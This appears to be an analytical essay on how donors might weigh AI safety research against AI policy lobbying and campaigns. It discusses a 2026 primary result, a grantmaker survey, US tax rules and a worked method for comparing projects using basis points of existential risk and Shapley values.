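Bores lost the primary on 23 June 2026 to Micah Lasher, another state legislator. Our Town Downtown's *Bores in Defeat Says A.I is “the Fight of Our Time”* (2026) gives Lasher about 39.1% of the vote and Bores 34%.

The loss is only weak evidence against Neyman's forecasts, since he gave Bores a 20% chance in October and a 30% chance in April. In November 2025 a prediction market put the chance at about 10%. Suppose an observer thought then that Neyman and the market were equally likely to have the right number. A loss had an 80% chance if Neyman was right and about a 90% chance if the market was, so after the result the observer should still put the chance that Neyman was right at 47%.

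If turnout was about 90,000, as in other recent primaries there, the gap was around 4,600 votes, so another 1,000 votes for Bores wouldn't have changed the result. Neyman's model had given a probability of more than 98% that they wouldn't. The donations could still have been a good bet, just as the flood barrier could be worth building even if the town never floods.

In October, Neyman had assumed that an opposing technology group would spend about $2 million if it became fully involved. Our Town Downtown reports that political groups linked to technology and AI companies spent an estimated $27 million on the race. According to Jewish Insider's *Micah Lasher, experienced lawmaker with close ties to Jewish community, wins race* (2026), former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million supporting Lasher, twice what Neyman had expected in April. With so much advertising already, another $3,500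 probably bought fewer votes than even the April estimate suggests.

The election result could not show how much electing Bores would reduce existential risk. Forecasters could test the election half of the model by scoring many similar predictions, and campaigns could measure the cost of a vote by sending advertisements to randomly chosen voters.

The loss may also have consequences that the estimate mostly ignored. If it frightens other legislators away from regulating AI, running for office on this issue was riskier than it seemed. But that damage would also make donations to such a candidate more valuable, because the gap between winning and losing would be larger.

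### What grantmakers would trade

A blogger asked readers with experience in AI alignment, especially in grantmaking, how they would trade various goods against each other. Of the 61 people who answered, the blogger excluded 11, mostly for failing a question that checked whether they understood the task.

The survey's unit of value was one extra graduate of a programme like MATS, typical rather than marginal, who becomes a technical alignment researcher. Respondents said how many of these researchers they would exchange for things such as a new AI journalist or an extra $1 million in the hands of a smart grantmaker who shared their values. The median answers implied that one researcher was worth $125,000 in such a grantmaker's hands.

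Another item was a five-percentage-point improvement in American AI policy. At the median, respondents valued this the same as about $8.1 million for a grantmaker, about 65 researchers, 13 technical AI academics or 32.5 good explanatory videos. Separating people with policy experience from those with technical experience, or giving more weight to those the blogger trusted most, made little difference.

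One critic, who admitted to being biased, found these answers far too pessimistic about policy. The American government can make binding rules for all the leading AI companies and spends about $6 trillion a year, so the critic thought a 5% improvement in its AI policy must be worth far more than 13 academics. Someone replied that the best AI think tanks were asking for $2 million to $5 million and seemed influential, so a grantmaker with $8 million might improve policy by 5%.

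Others doubted that everyone had the same 5% in mind. If it means making the government 5% more competent at handling AI risk, and its competence is close to zero, the improvement is tiny. The survey instead defined it as moving American AI policy from the 50th to the 55th percentile of possible outcomes, ranked by how good the respondent thinks they are. Even under this definition, one commenter would probably have chosen the videos, because the outcomes at those two percentiles didn't seem very different. Someone who thinks that good and bad policies lead to very different futures should choose the policy improvement.

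Neyman's figures show roughly how large the disagreement is. If going from unwise to wise government decisions removes 5 percentage points of existential risk, and an improvement of five percentiles is a twentieth of the way, that improvement averts 25 basis points. At $8.1 million, that is about $320,000 per basis point, less than a fifth of the lowest price in NunoSempere's range for research. Unless they had a different improvement in mind, people who gave the median answer must therefore think that policy matters much less than Neyman does, or that grantmakers can find extraordinarily good projects.

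The cost of a researcher was also open to dispute. One commenter said that adding a person to a MATS cohort cost only about $20,000 to $25,000. That low cost doesn't prove that MATS should get more money, because it leaves out the dozens or hundreds of hours that most students have already spent studying the subject, often with help that somebody else paid for. The marginal graduate is probably also worse than a typical one.

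The policy jobs in the survey weren't a close match for the technical ones either. The same commenter said that one policy category described people with far too little experience and another people with far too much. The commenter wanted a price for someone who had worked in government long enough to know how it functions. The blogger recommended using the results only as a very rough starting point.

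### Whether donors should stop funding research

In 2026 a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum argued that individual donors should move their money from AI safety research to lobbying. The largest safety lobbying group spent $310,000 on lobbying in 2025, while the AI industry spent more than $100 million. Research groups such as FAR.AI and MATS each received tens of millions of dollars. The contributor also argued that companies can ignore safety research that slows them down unless the law requires them to use it.

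The difference in funding partly reflects American tax law. Donations to an ordinary charity, a 501(c)(3), are tax-deductible, but the charity can do only limited lobbying and cannot support candidates. A 501(c)(4) organisation can lobby without limit, but donations to it are not deductible. Most private foundations avoid giving to such groups, and some large funders also worry about their reputations. The contributor concluded that individuals are best placed to fill the funding gap.

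Losing the deduction is expensive for large donors. In the contributor's example, someone with an income of $5 million gives $1 million to a research charity and saves $341,250 in federal tax, so the gift costs $658,750. A lobbying group would receive only $658,750 for the same personal cost. Lobbying therefore has to do at least 1.5 times as much good per dollar received as research to be the better choice. Most of the estimates above are uncertain by much more than a factor of 1.5, so the tax rules alone are unlikely to settle the choice.

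The spending figures don't show that lobbying passes this test. A small group that opposes a well-funded industry may be the only opponent a legislator hears from, or it may have no influence. The contributor has better evidence from particular laws. A bill that would have made American chipmakers fill domestic orders before selling to certain countries passed the Senate, but failed in later negotiations after Nvidia lobbied against it. This suggests that lobbying can change results, though a safety group with a fraction of Nvidia's money and contacts might not have the same effect.

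One reply was that whether an organisation does research or advocacy matters more than its tax status. Some ordinary charities, such as PauseAI US and Palisade, also try to influence the public or politicians, and most big funders avoid them too, although their donors can still deduct their gifts from tax. The contributor agreed but still thought the funding shortage was worst among 501(c)(4) groups, which most foundations cannot easily fund.

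Another reader pointed out that the contributor had undercounted policy grants. The contributor had found only three among the 158 grants that Coefficient Giving, the largest funder in the field, listed for 2025, but the reader named several more worth over $1 million each. The contributor replied that these had gone to ordinary charities, which can do little lobbying. The correction weakens the claim that policy research lacks money, but not the claim that lobbying lacks money.

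A British reader with five or six years of experience in lobbying and advocacy wanted to move into AI safety but had seen only one or two suitable openings in the past year. If others have the same trouble, extra money could put experienced people to work quickly. The same reader thought pessimism about policy might be self-fulfilling, because donors who expect policy work to fail don't fund it, and it then achieves little.

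A harder problem for donors is that lobbying happens mostly in private. Donors can read researchers' published work or ask an expert to, but a group that quietly persuades a legislator to change a clause may have no evidence to show them. One participant in the discussion favoured ControlAI, a group that campaigns against the development of superintelligent AI, largely because it publishes a lot about what it does, but at the time it accepted only donations of $100,000 or more.

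## How to compare research and policy on one scale

Published estimates can't tell a donor whether the next $1 million should go to a research grant or a campaign, because the estimators assumed different levels of risk and counted different costs. A donor can make a fairer comparison by estimating both projects together, in six steps:

1. Choose the unit closest to what the donor ultimately values.
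2. Estimate both projects in the same possible worlds.
3. Convert the benefits into the chosen unit within each world before averaging across worlds.
4. Use marginal effects for both projects.
5. Count every scarce resource that each project uses, including people's time.
6. Repeat the ranking in a second unit and explain any reversal.

### A research grant against a campaign for a law

Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI safety researchers spend $500 million a year and lower existential risk by 40 basis points a year. On average, $1 million averts 0.08 basis points. The best projects already have money, so assume that another $1 million averts only a quarter as much, 0.02 basis points.

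Meanwhile, a campaign is trying to pass a law on advanced AI. Another $1 million would raise the law's chance of passing by 0.5 percentage points. Officials have a 50% chance of enforcing it properly, and an enforced law would lower existential risk by 10 basis points. Multiplying 0.5% by 50% by 10 gives 0.025 basis points, so the campaign beats research by a quarter. (A donor who used the research average of 0.08 would have thought research three times as good as the campaign.)

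Now suppose that research prevents catastrophes that would destroy all the value of the future, while the law mostly prevents ones that would destroy only part of it. If different groups divide future resources between them, as *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests they may, a catastrophe could ruin most of the future but not all of it. If the average loss that the law prevents is 75% of the future, the campaign does only as much good as averting 0.01875 basis points of total loss, and research now does more good than the campaign.

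The research grant may also need a senior researcher to supervise the work. Suppose this person would otherwise have done something worth $500,000 more than the grant pays for their time. The grant then costs $1.5 million in total and averts 0.0133 basis points of risk per $1 million, so the campaign again averts more risk per dollar.

| What the donor counts | Research, per $1 million | Campaign, per $1 million |
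|---|---|---|
| Basis points averted | 0.02 | 0.025 |
| The same, adjusted for the size of the loss | 0.02 | 0.01875 |
| The same, with scarce staff time as a cost | 0.0133 | 0.01875 |

### Choosing a unit and checking it against another

A donor who cares about the whole future should trust the second row over the first. Changing the unit reversed the ranking because the law prevents more catastrophes but milder ones. The ranking reverses only if the average loss from the catastrophes the law prevents is below 80%, so a donor who finds this reversal should investigate that average next.

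The ranking can also reverse because nobody knows how much a dollar achieves, as in the two-world example. In that case, the donor should use the unit whose value is the same in every world. If the ranking reverses because one unit counts people alive today and the other counts all future generations, the donor has to decide whom to help.

The unit also has to cover every important effect of the projects. Pannell Discussions' *Ranking projects based on cost-effectiveness*, a post on an economics blog, considers a conservation project that makes a species more likely to survive but pollutes water. The evaluator can't subtract pollution from a probability of survival, and ignoring the pollution could easily produce the wrong ranking. Measuring the surveillance system from the earlier example in basis points creates the same problem.

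### The same worlds for both projects

Suppose the research estimate assumes a 10% existential risk from AI, while the campaign's estimate assumes 20%. If the law would remove the same fraction of the risk in either case, using 10% for both estimates lowers the risk it averts from 10 basis points to 5, and the campaign's first figure falls from 0.025 to 0.0125. The campaign's apparent lead came from its higher risk assumption.

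The donor also has to convert each possible outcome to basis points of total loss before averaging, because the risk averted and the share of the future at stake may be correlated. For example, an enforced law might be equally likely to avert 18 basis points of risk from catastrophes that would destroy 55% of the future, or 2 basis points from catastrophes that would destroy 95%. The law is then worth 9.9 basis points of total loss in the first case and 1.9 in the second, an average of 5.9. Multiplying the average risk averted (10 basis points) by the average share destroyed (75%) would give 7.5, which is too high.

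If the catastrophes were worse in the world where the law averts more risk, the average would be 9.1. The campaign would then avert 0.02275 basis points per $1 million, more than research would, even before the donor counted staff time. The 75% in the worked example therefore has to be an average over the catastrophes that the law would prevent.

The steps in the campaign's chain can also be linked, because a government that is friendly to the law is more likely both to pass it and to enforce it. Suppose $1 million adds 0.9 percentage points to the chance of passing the law under a friendly government, where enforcement is 90% likely, and 0.1 points under a hostile one, where enforcement is 10% likely. If the two governments are equally likely, the averages are still 0.5 points and 50%, but the campaign averts 0.041 basis points of risk instead of the 0.025 found by multiplying the averages.

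Errors that affect both projects equally matter much less. If both effects are proportional to the total risk from AI, a campaign that is 1.25 times as good as research at a 1% risk is also 1.25 times as good at a 30% risk. If the risk could be anywhere between those levels, each estimate would have a thirtyfold range and the two ranges would overlap almost completely, but the ranking would stay the same. An evaluator who runs simulations should use the same level of risk for both projects in each run, so that this shared uncertainty cancels out.

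Costs can also be uncertain. Suppose a research project will avert 0.04 basis points and is equally likely to cost $1 million or $3 million. The two possible ratios average 0.027 basis points per $1 million, but the expected cost is $2 million, so the expected return is only 0.02 basis points per $1 million. The donor should again divide the average effect by the average cost rather than average the ratios, as the discussion *1/E(X) is not E(1/X)* explains. Both methods give the same answer if the grant is fixed at $1 million and only the effect is uncertain.

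### What the next $1 million changes

A marginal effect includes what other funders do in response. *Shapley values* (Sempere, 2019) discusses a case in which the Against Malaria Foundation commits $1 million to bed nets. Without that commitment, DFID, then the British aid department, would have spent $500,000 on the same nets. DFID instead spends that money on something half as good, so the foundation's $1 million adds only $750,000 worth of benefit. If the research grant displaced another funder's money in the same way, it would avert 0.015 basis points of risk instead of 0.02.

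NunoSempere starts from the whole research field because one researcher's effect is too small to picture. A donor could check a campaign's estimate the same way. Suppose all AI policy groups together spend $100 million a year, and their average dollar does four times as much good as their next one. If the next $1 million averts 0.025 basis points of existential risk, these groups must be averting 10 basis points a year. A donor who finds that implausible should lower the campaign's estimate.

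Ratios can also mislead a donor who is choosing between versions of one project. Suppose a $1 million version of the campaign averts 0.03 basis points and a $5 million version averts 0.12. The small version averts more per dollar. But if the remaining $4 million could only go to research at 0.02 per $1 million, the small campaign and the research together would avert 0.11, slightly less than the large campaign alone. Pannell Discussions warns that ranking by cost-effectiveness is therefore biased towards small versions, though it works well for unrelated projects.

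### Scarce staff as a cost

Hospitals also run short of things that money can't quickly buy. *Rationing in an era of multiple tight constraints* (Dakin and Tsiachristas, 2024) describes a partly hypothetical health service with £1.4 billion and 128,000 hours of operating theatre time. Approving every treatment that gives enough health for its price would take about 30,000 more theatre hours than the service has. A stricter limit on the price would keep spending within the budget, but there would still be too little theatre time.

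One remedy is to give extra weight to money spent on whatever is scarce. The weight is the health gained from spending another £1 on the scarce resource divided by the health gained from adding another £1 to the general budget. Dakin and Tsiachristas gave each £1 of operating theatre time a weight of 5.36, using old rules on who could have a joint replacement as a clue to how scarce theatres were.

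In the worked example, suppose the grant pays $125,000 for the senior researcher's time, and an extra dollar's worth of such time does five times as much good as an extra dollar of grant money. The time is then worth $625,000, which is $500,000 more than the grant pays. If some researchers are worth $10 million a year, as Stein-Perlman suggested, a tenth of a year of their time costs $1 million, whatever their salary.

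The donor has to apply the same test to the campaign, because experienced lobbyists and legislators willing to champion a bill are also scarce. If the campaign used more than about $406,000 worth of their time beyond what it paid for, research would be ahead again. These weights also rise as projects use up the supply. A weight of five that is right for one grant may be far too low for ten grants that all need the same few supervisors.

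### Possible harm

Harm counts as a negative benefit rather than a cost. Suppose the extra $1 million also adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of a backlash, and a backlash would raise existential risk by 5 basis points of total loss. The expected harm is 0.005 basis points, which lowers the campaign's expected benefit from 0.01875 to 0.01375 basis points, only about 3% more than that of research.

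Research can also do harm, for example by making dangerous systems easier to build. This harm is easier to miss than a policy failure, because a failed bill makes the news, while nobody may ever trace a faster AI system back to a safety paper. In evaluating a new grant, only the harm it would add counts. Even if safety research once did harm by drawing attention to AI, NunoSempere suggests that it may no longer do so, because everyone has noticed AI by now. If that is right, a donor can believe that past safety research did harm and still fund a new project.

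### When research and policy need each other

So far the comparison has treated the two projects' effects as separate. But a law that requires companies to test their models may achieve little until researchers develop a good test, and companies may ignore that test until the law requires it.

In an extreme medical version of this problem, a test that shows whether a cancer drug will suit a patient is worthless if nobody will prescribe the drug. Dakin and Gray (2018), in *Decision Making for Healthcare Resource Allocation*, say that two treatments interact when each changes the other's costs or benefits. They recommend comparing every combination: neither treatment, each one alone, and both.

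Two interventions can also interact so that they are worth less together than the sum of their separate values. In one of their examples, statins cost £13,541 for each year of healthy life gained, and blood pressure drugs cost £16,119. Both are below a limit of £20,000, so a health service that judged them separately would buy both. But both prevent heart attacks and strokes, so a patient already taking statins has less risk left to reduce. Adding the blood pressure drugs to statins costs £54,760 per year gained, so the service should buy only statins. A law could likewise add little if research had already persuaded companies to take the same precautions.

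Suppose instead that developing a safety test and passing a law that requires tests would avert 0.1 and 0.15 basis points of risk on their own, but 0.5 together. Each costs $10 million, and other projects avert 0.2 basis points for that amount. A donor who judged the test and the law separately would reject both. But together they avert 0.5 basis points for $20 million, compared with 0.4 from other projects, so a donor who can afford both should fund them.

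A donor who can afford only the test has to estimate how likely someone else is to fund the law. The test adds 0.35 if someone does and 0.1 if no one does, so it is better than the alternatives when that likelihood is above 40%.

The test averts a further 0.35 basis points of risk in a world that has the law, and the law averts a further 0.4 in a world that has the test. If each group reported its contribution this way, together they would claim 0.75 basis points, although they averted only 0.5.

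### What Shapley values would do

The Shapley value is a rule from game theory for dividing credit so that the shares add up to the total. Each participant's share is the average of what it adds on joining, taken over every order in which the participants could have joined. The test adds 0.1 if it comes first and 0.35 if it comes second, so its share is 0.225. The law's share is the average of 0.15 and 0.4, or 0.275, and the two shares add up to 0.5.

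Sempere's essay recommends that donors try to maximise their own Shapley value per dollar. Suppose Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. They can jointly fund a large project that needs $2,000 and produces 15 units of good, or each fund a small project that needs $1,000 and produces 10 units. The two small projects are the better plan because they produce 20 units in total. But if both donors gave to the large project, each could truthfully say that 15 units depended on their gift, which is more than the 10 from a small project. The Shapley value credits each donor with 7.5 units for the large project and 10 for a small one, so maximising it leads them to fund the small projects.

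This is a good reason for Alice and Bob to talk, but they can compare totals of 20 and 15 without Shapley values. If Bob has already committed his money to the large project and can't take it back, Alice should complete it, because her gift adds 15 units there and 10 anywhere else. If she went by her Shapley value, she would choose the small project, and the total would be 10 instead of 15.

The same thing can happen with the safety test. If the law is certain to get its funding, the test adds 0.35 basis points of risk reduction. A donor who used the test's Shapley value of 0.225 would choose another $10 million project that averts 0.3 basis points, and so would avert less risk.

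Shapley values also depend on how one counts the participants. In another of Sempere's examples, an Indian state spends $60 million on vaccination, and a charity sends reminders that get another 500,000 people vaccinated. If the government counts as one participant, the charity gets credit for 250,000 people, at $0.40 each. If it counts as ten necessary agencies, the charity's credit falls to about 45,000 people, at $2.20 each. For the law, an evaluator would have to decide whether to count Congress as one participant or 535.

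In practice nobody can calculate Shapley values for existential risk, because that would require knowing what would have happened under every combination of participants. NunoSempere suggests approximating them by reducing an estimate in proportion to the number of people needed or the number of steps involved. This could be useful for sharing credit after a success, but it would be a mistake when choosing a grant, because the campaign's estimate of 0.5 percentage points already includes the chance that other people won't do their part. Reducing it again would count that chance twice and penalise campaigns merely for involving many people. If those people would otherwise have done other valuable work, the donor should subtract the value of that work.

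### Limits on who may fund political work

The law may prevent a donor from funding a campaign even when it is the better project. Ordinary American charities can do only limited lobbying and can't support candidates. American law also caps what one person can give to a candidate and bars most foreign citizens from donating to election campaigns.

Tax can change the ranking for everyone else. The donor in the earlier example paid $658,750 after tax for a $1 million gift to a research charity. Adding the $500,000 of staff time brings the cost of the research to about $1.16 million, so it would avert 0.0173 basis points per $1 million. The campaign, whose donors get no deduction, would avert 0.01375 basis points per $1 million after allowing for a backlash. This donor should choose research, while one who can't use the deduction has a slight reason to choose the campaign.

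On the other hand, money that can legally go to lobbying is scarce. If a foundation would fund the research but can't fund the campaign, an individual who pays for the research spends money that could have gone to the campaign on something the foundation would have covered. The foundation's money may then go to something worse. So an individual could reasonably favour the campaign even when research looks somewhat better, as long as the foundation really would fund that research.

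### Relative comparisons and intermediate outputs

Some of these estimates are so uncertain that it may be easier to compare two projects directly. An evaluator may have no idea how many basis points of existential risk a research paper averts, but be fairly sure that it is twice as useful as another paper on the same subject. With enough of these comparisons, an evaluator can place many projects on one scale and convert to basis points later.

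Sempere's *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers* tested this approach on six researchers. Each spent an hour or two comparing 15 pieces of writing, from a forum comment to Claude Shannon's founding paper on information theory. They mostly agreed on the order but not on how much more valuable one piece was than another. One researcher rated the best work about 100,000 times as valuable as the worst, and another rated it about 4 trillion times as valuable.

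Individuals also contradicted themselves. One researcher's answers to a series of comparisons implied that one work was 400 times as valuable as another, but when he compared the two directly, he said 33 times. Sempere had hoped to use the group's average as a trusted unit of research value, but gave up the idea.

The enormous ranges may not all be mistakes. A commenter argued that a short encyclopedia entry had 100,000 times fewer readers than a famous book, covered a topic 1,000 times less important and made 1,000 times fewer new points, which multiply to a hundred-billion-fold difference. But multiplying these factors assumes that value is proportional to each one, which is hard to check. The participants had little time, and they might have agreed more if they had discussed their largest disagreements. Comparing a paper with a law would probably be even harder, because few people know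 both kinds of work well.

Evaluators can also compare projects by an intermediate output, a result on the way to lower risk. This works best if both projects are meant to produce the same one. Suppose the research and the campaign for the law are both meant to get five AI companies to adopt a safety test. The research raises the chance that two companies adopt it voluntarily by 2 percentage points, which is 0.04 extra adoptions on average. The campaign raises the chance that all five have to adopt it by 0.25 percentage points, or 0.0125 extra adoptions. The donor can compare these figures without knowing how much risk the test averts.

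The weakness of counting adoptions is that they may not be equally valuable. If a single careless company could cause the catastrophe, getting all five to adopt the test could be worth far more than two and a half times as much as getting two. NunoSempere still recommends intermediate outputs over most other methods, in the hope that they rise roughly in line with what matters. NunoSempere rejects checklist scores because a project with twice the score isn't necessarily twice as good.

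### When to rely on judgement

The campaign's first estimate depends on three guesses. If each could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the true figure could be anywhere from 0.003 to 0.2 basis points, so the campaign's estimated lead of a quarter over research is very weak evidence that it is better. An experienced grantmaker who knows the people running both projects may reasonably trust that knowledge more than the arithmetic. Even Coefficient Giving, which uses a common unit to compare health with income, says its methods for evaluating cost-effectiveness are most developed in global health and wellbeing.

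One reply is that a grantmaker who relies on judgement still has to compare a law with a paper, but nobody else can see how they do it. The six researchers' answers suggest that two respected grantmakers could disagree by a factor of a thousand without noticing. If they write down even a poor model, they can see where they disagree, and they can still overrule the model if they know something it leaves out.

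A close result can also be a reason to investigate further. Suppose staff time isn't scarce and there is no risk of backlash, so that research averts 0.02 basis points per $1 million and the campaign 0.01875. The campaign's figure might be an average of two equally likely possibilities, 0.035 and 0.0025. A donor who could find out which was true would fund the campaign in the first case and research in the second, averting an average of 0.0275 basis points per $1 million. If returns didn't diminish, a donor with $10 million could spend up to $2.7 million on investigating and still avert as much risk on average as by giving everything to research.
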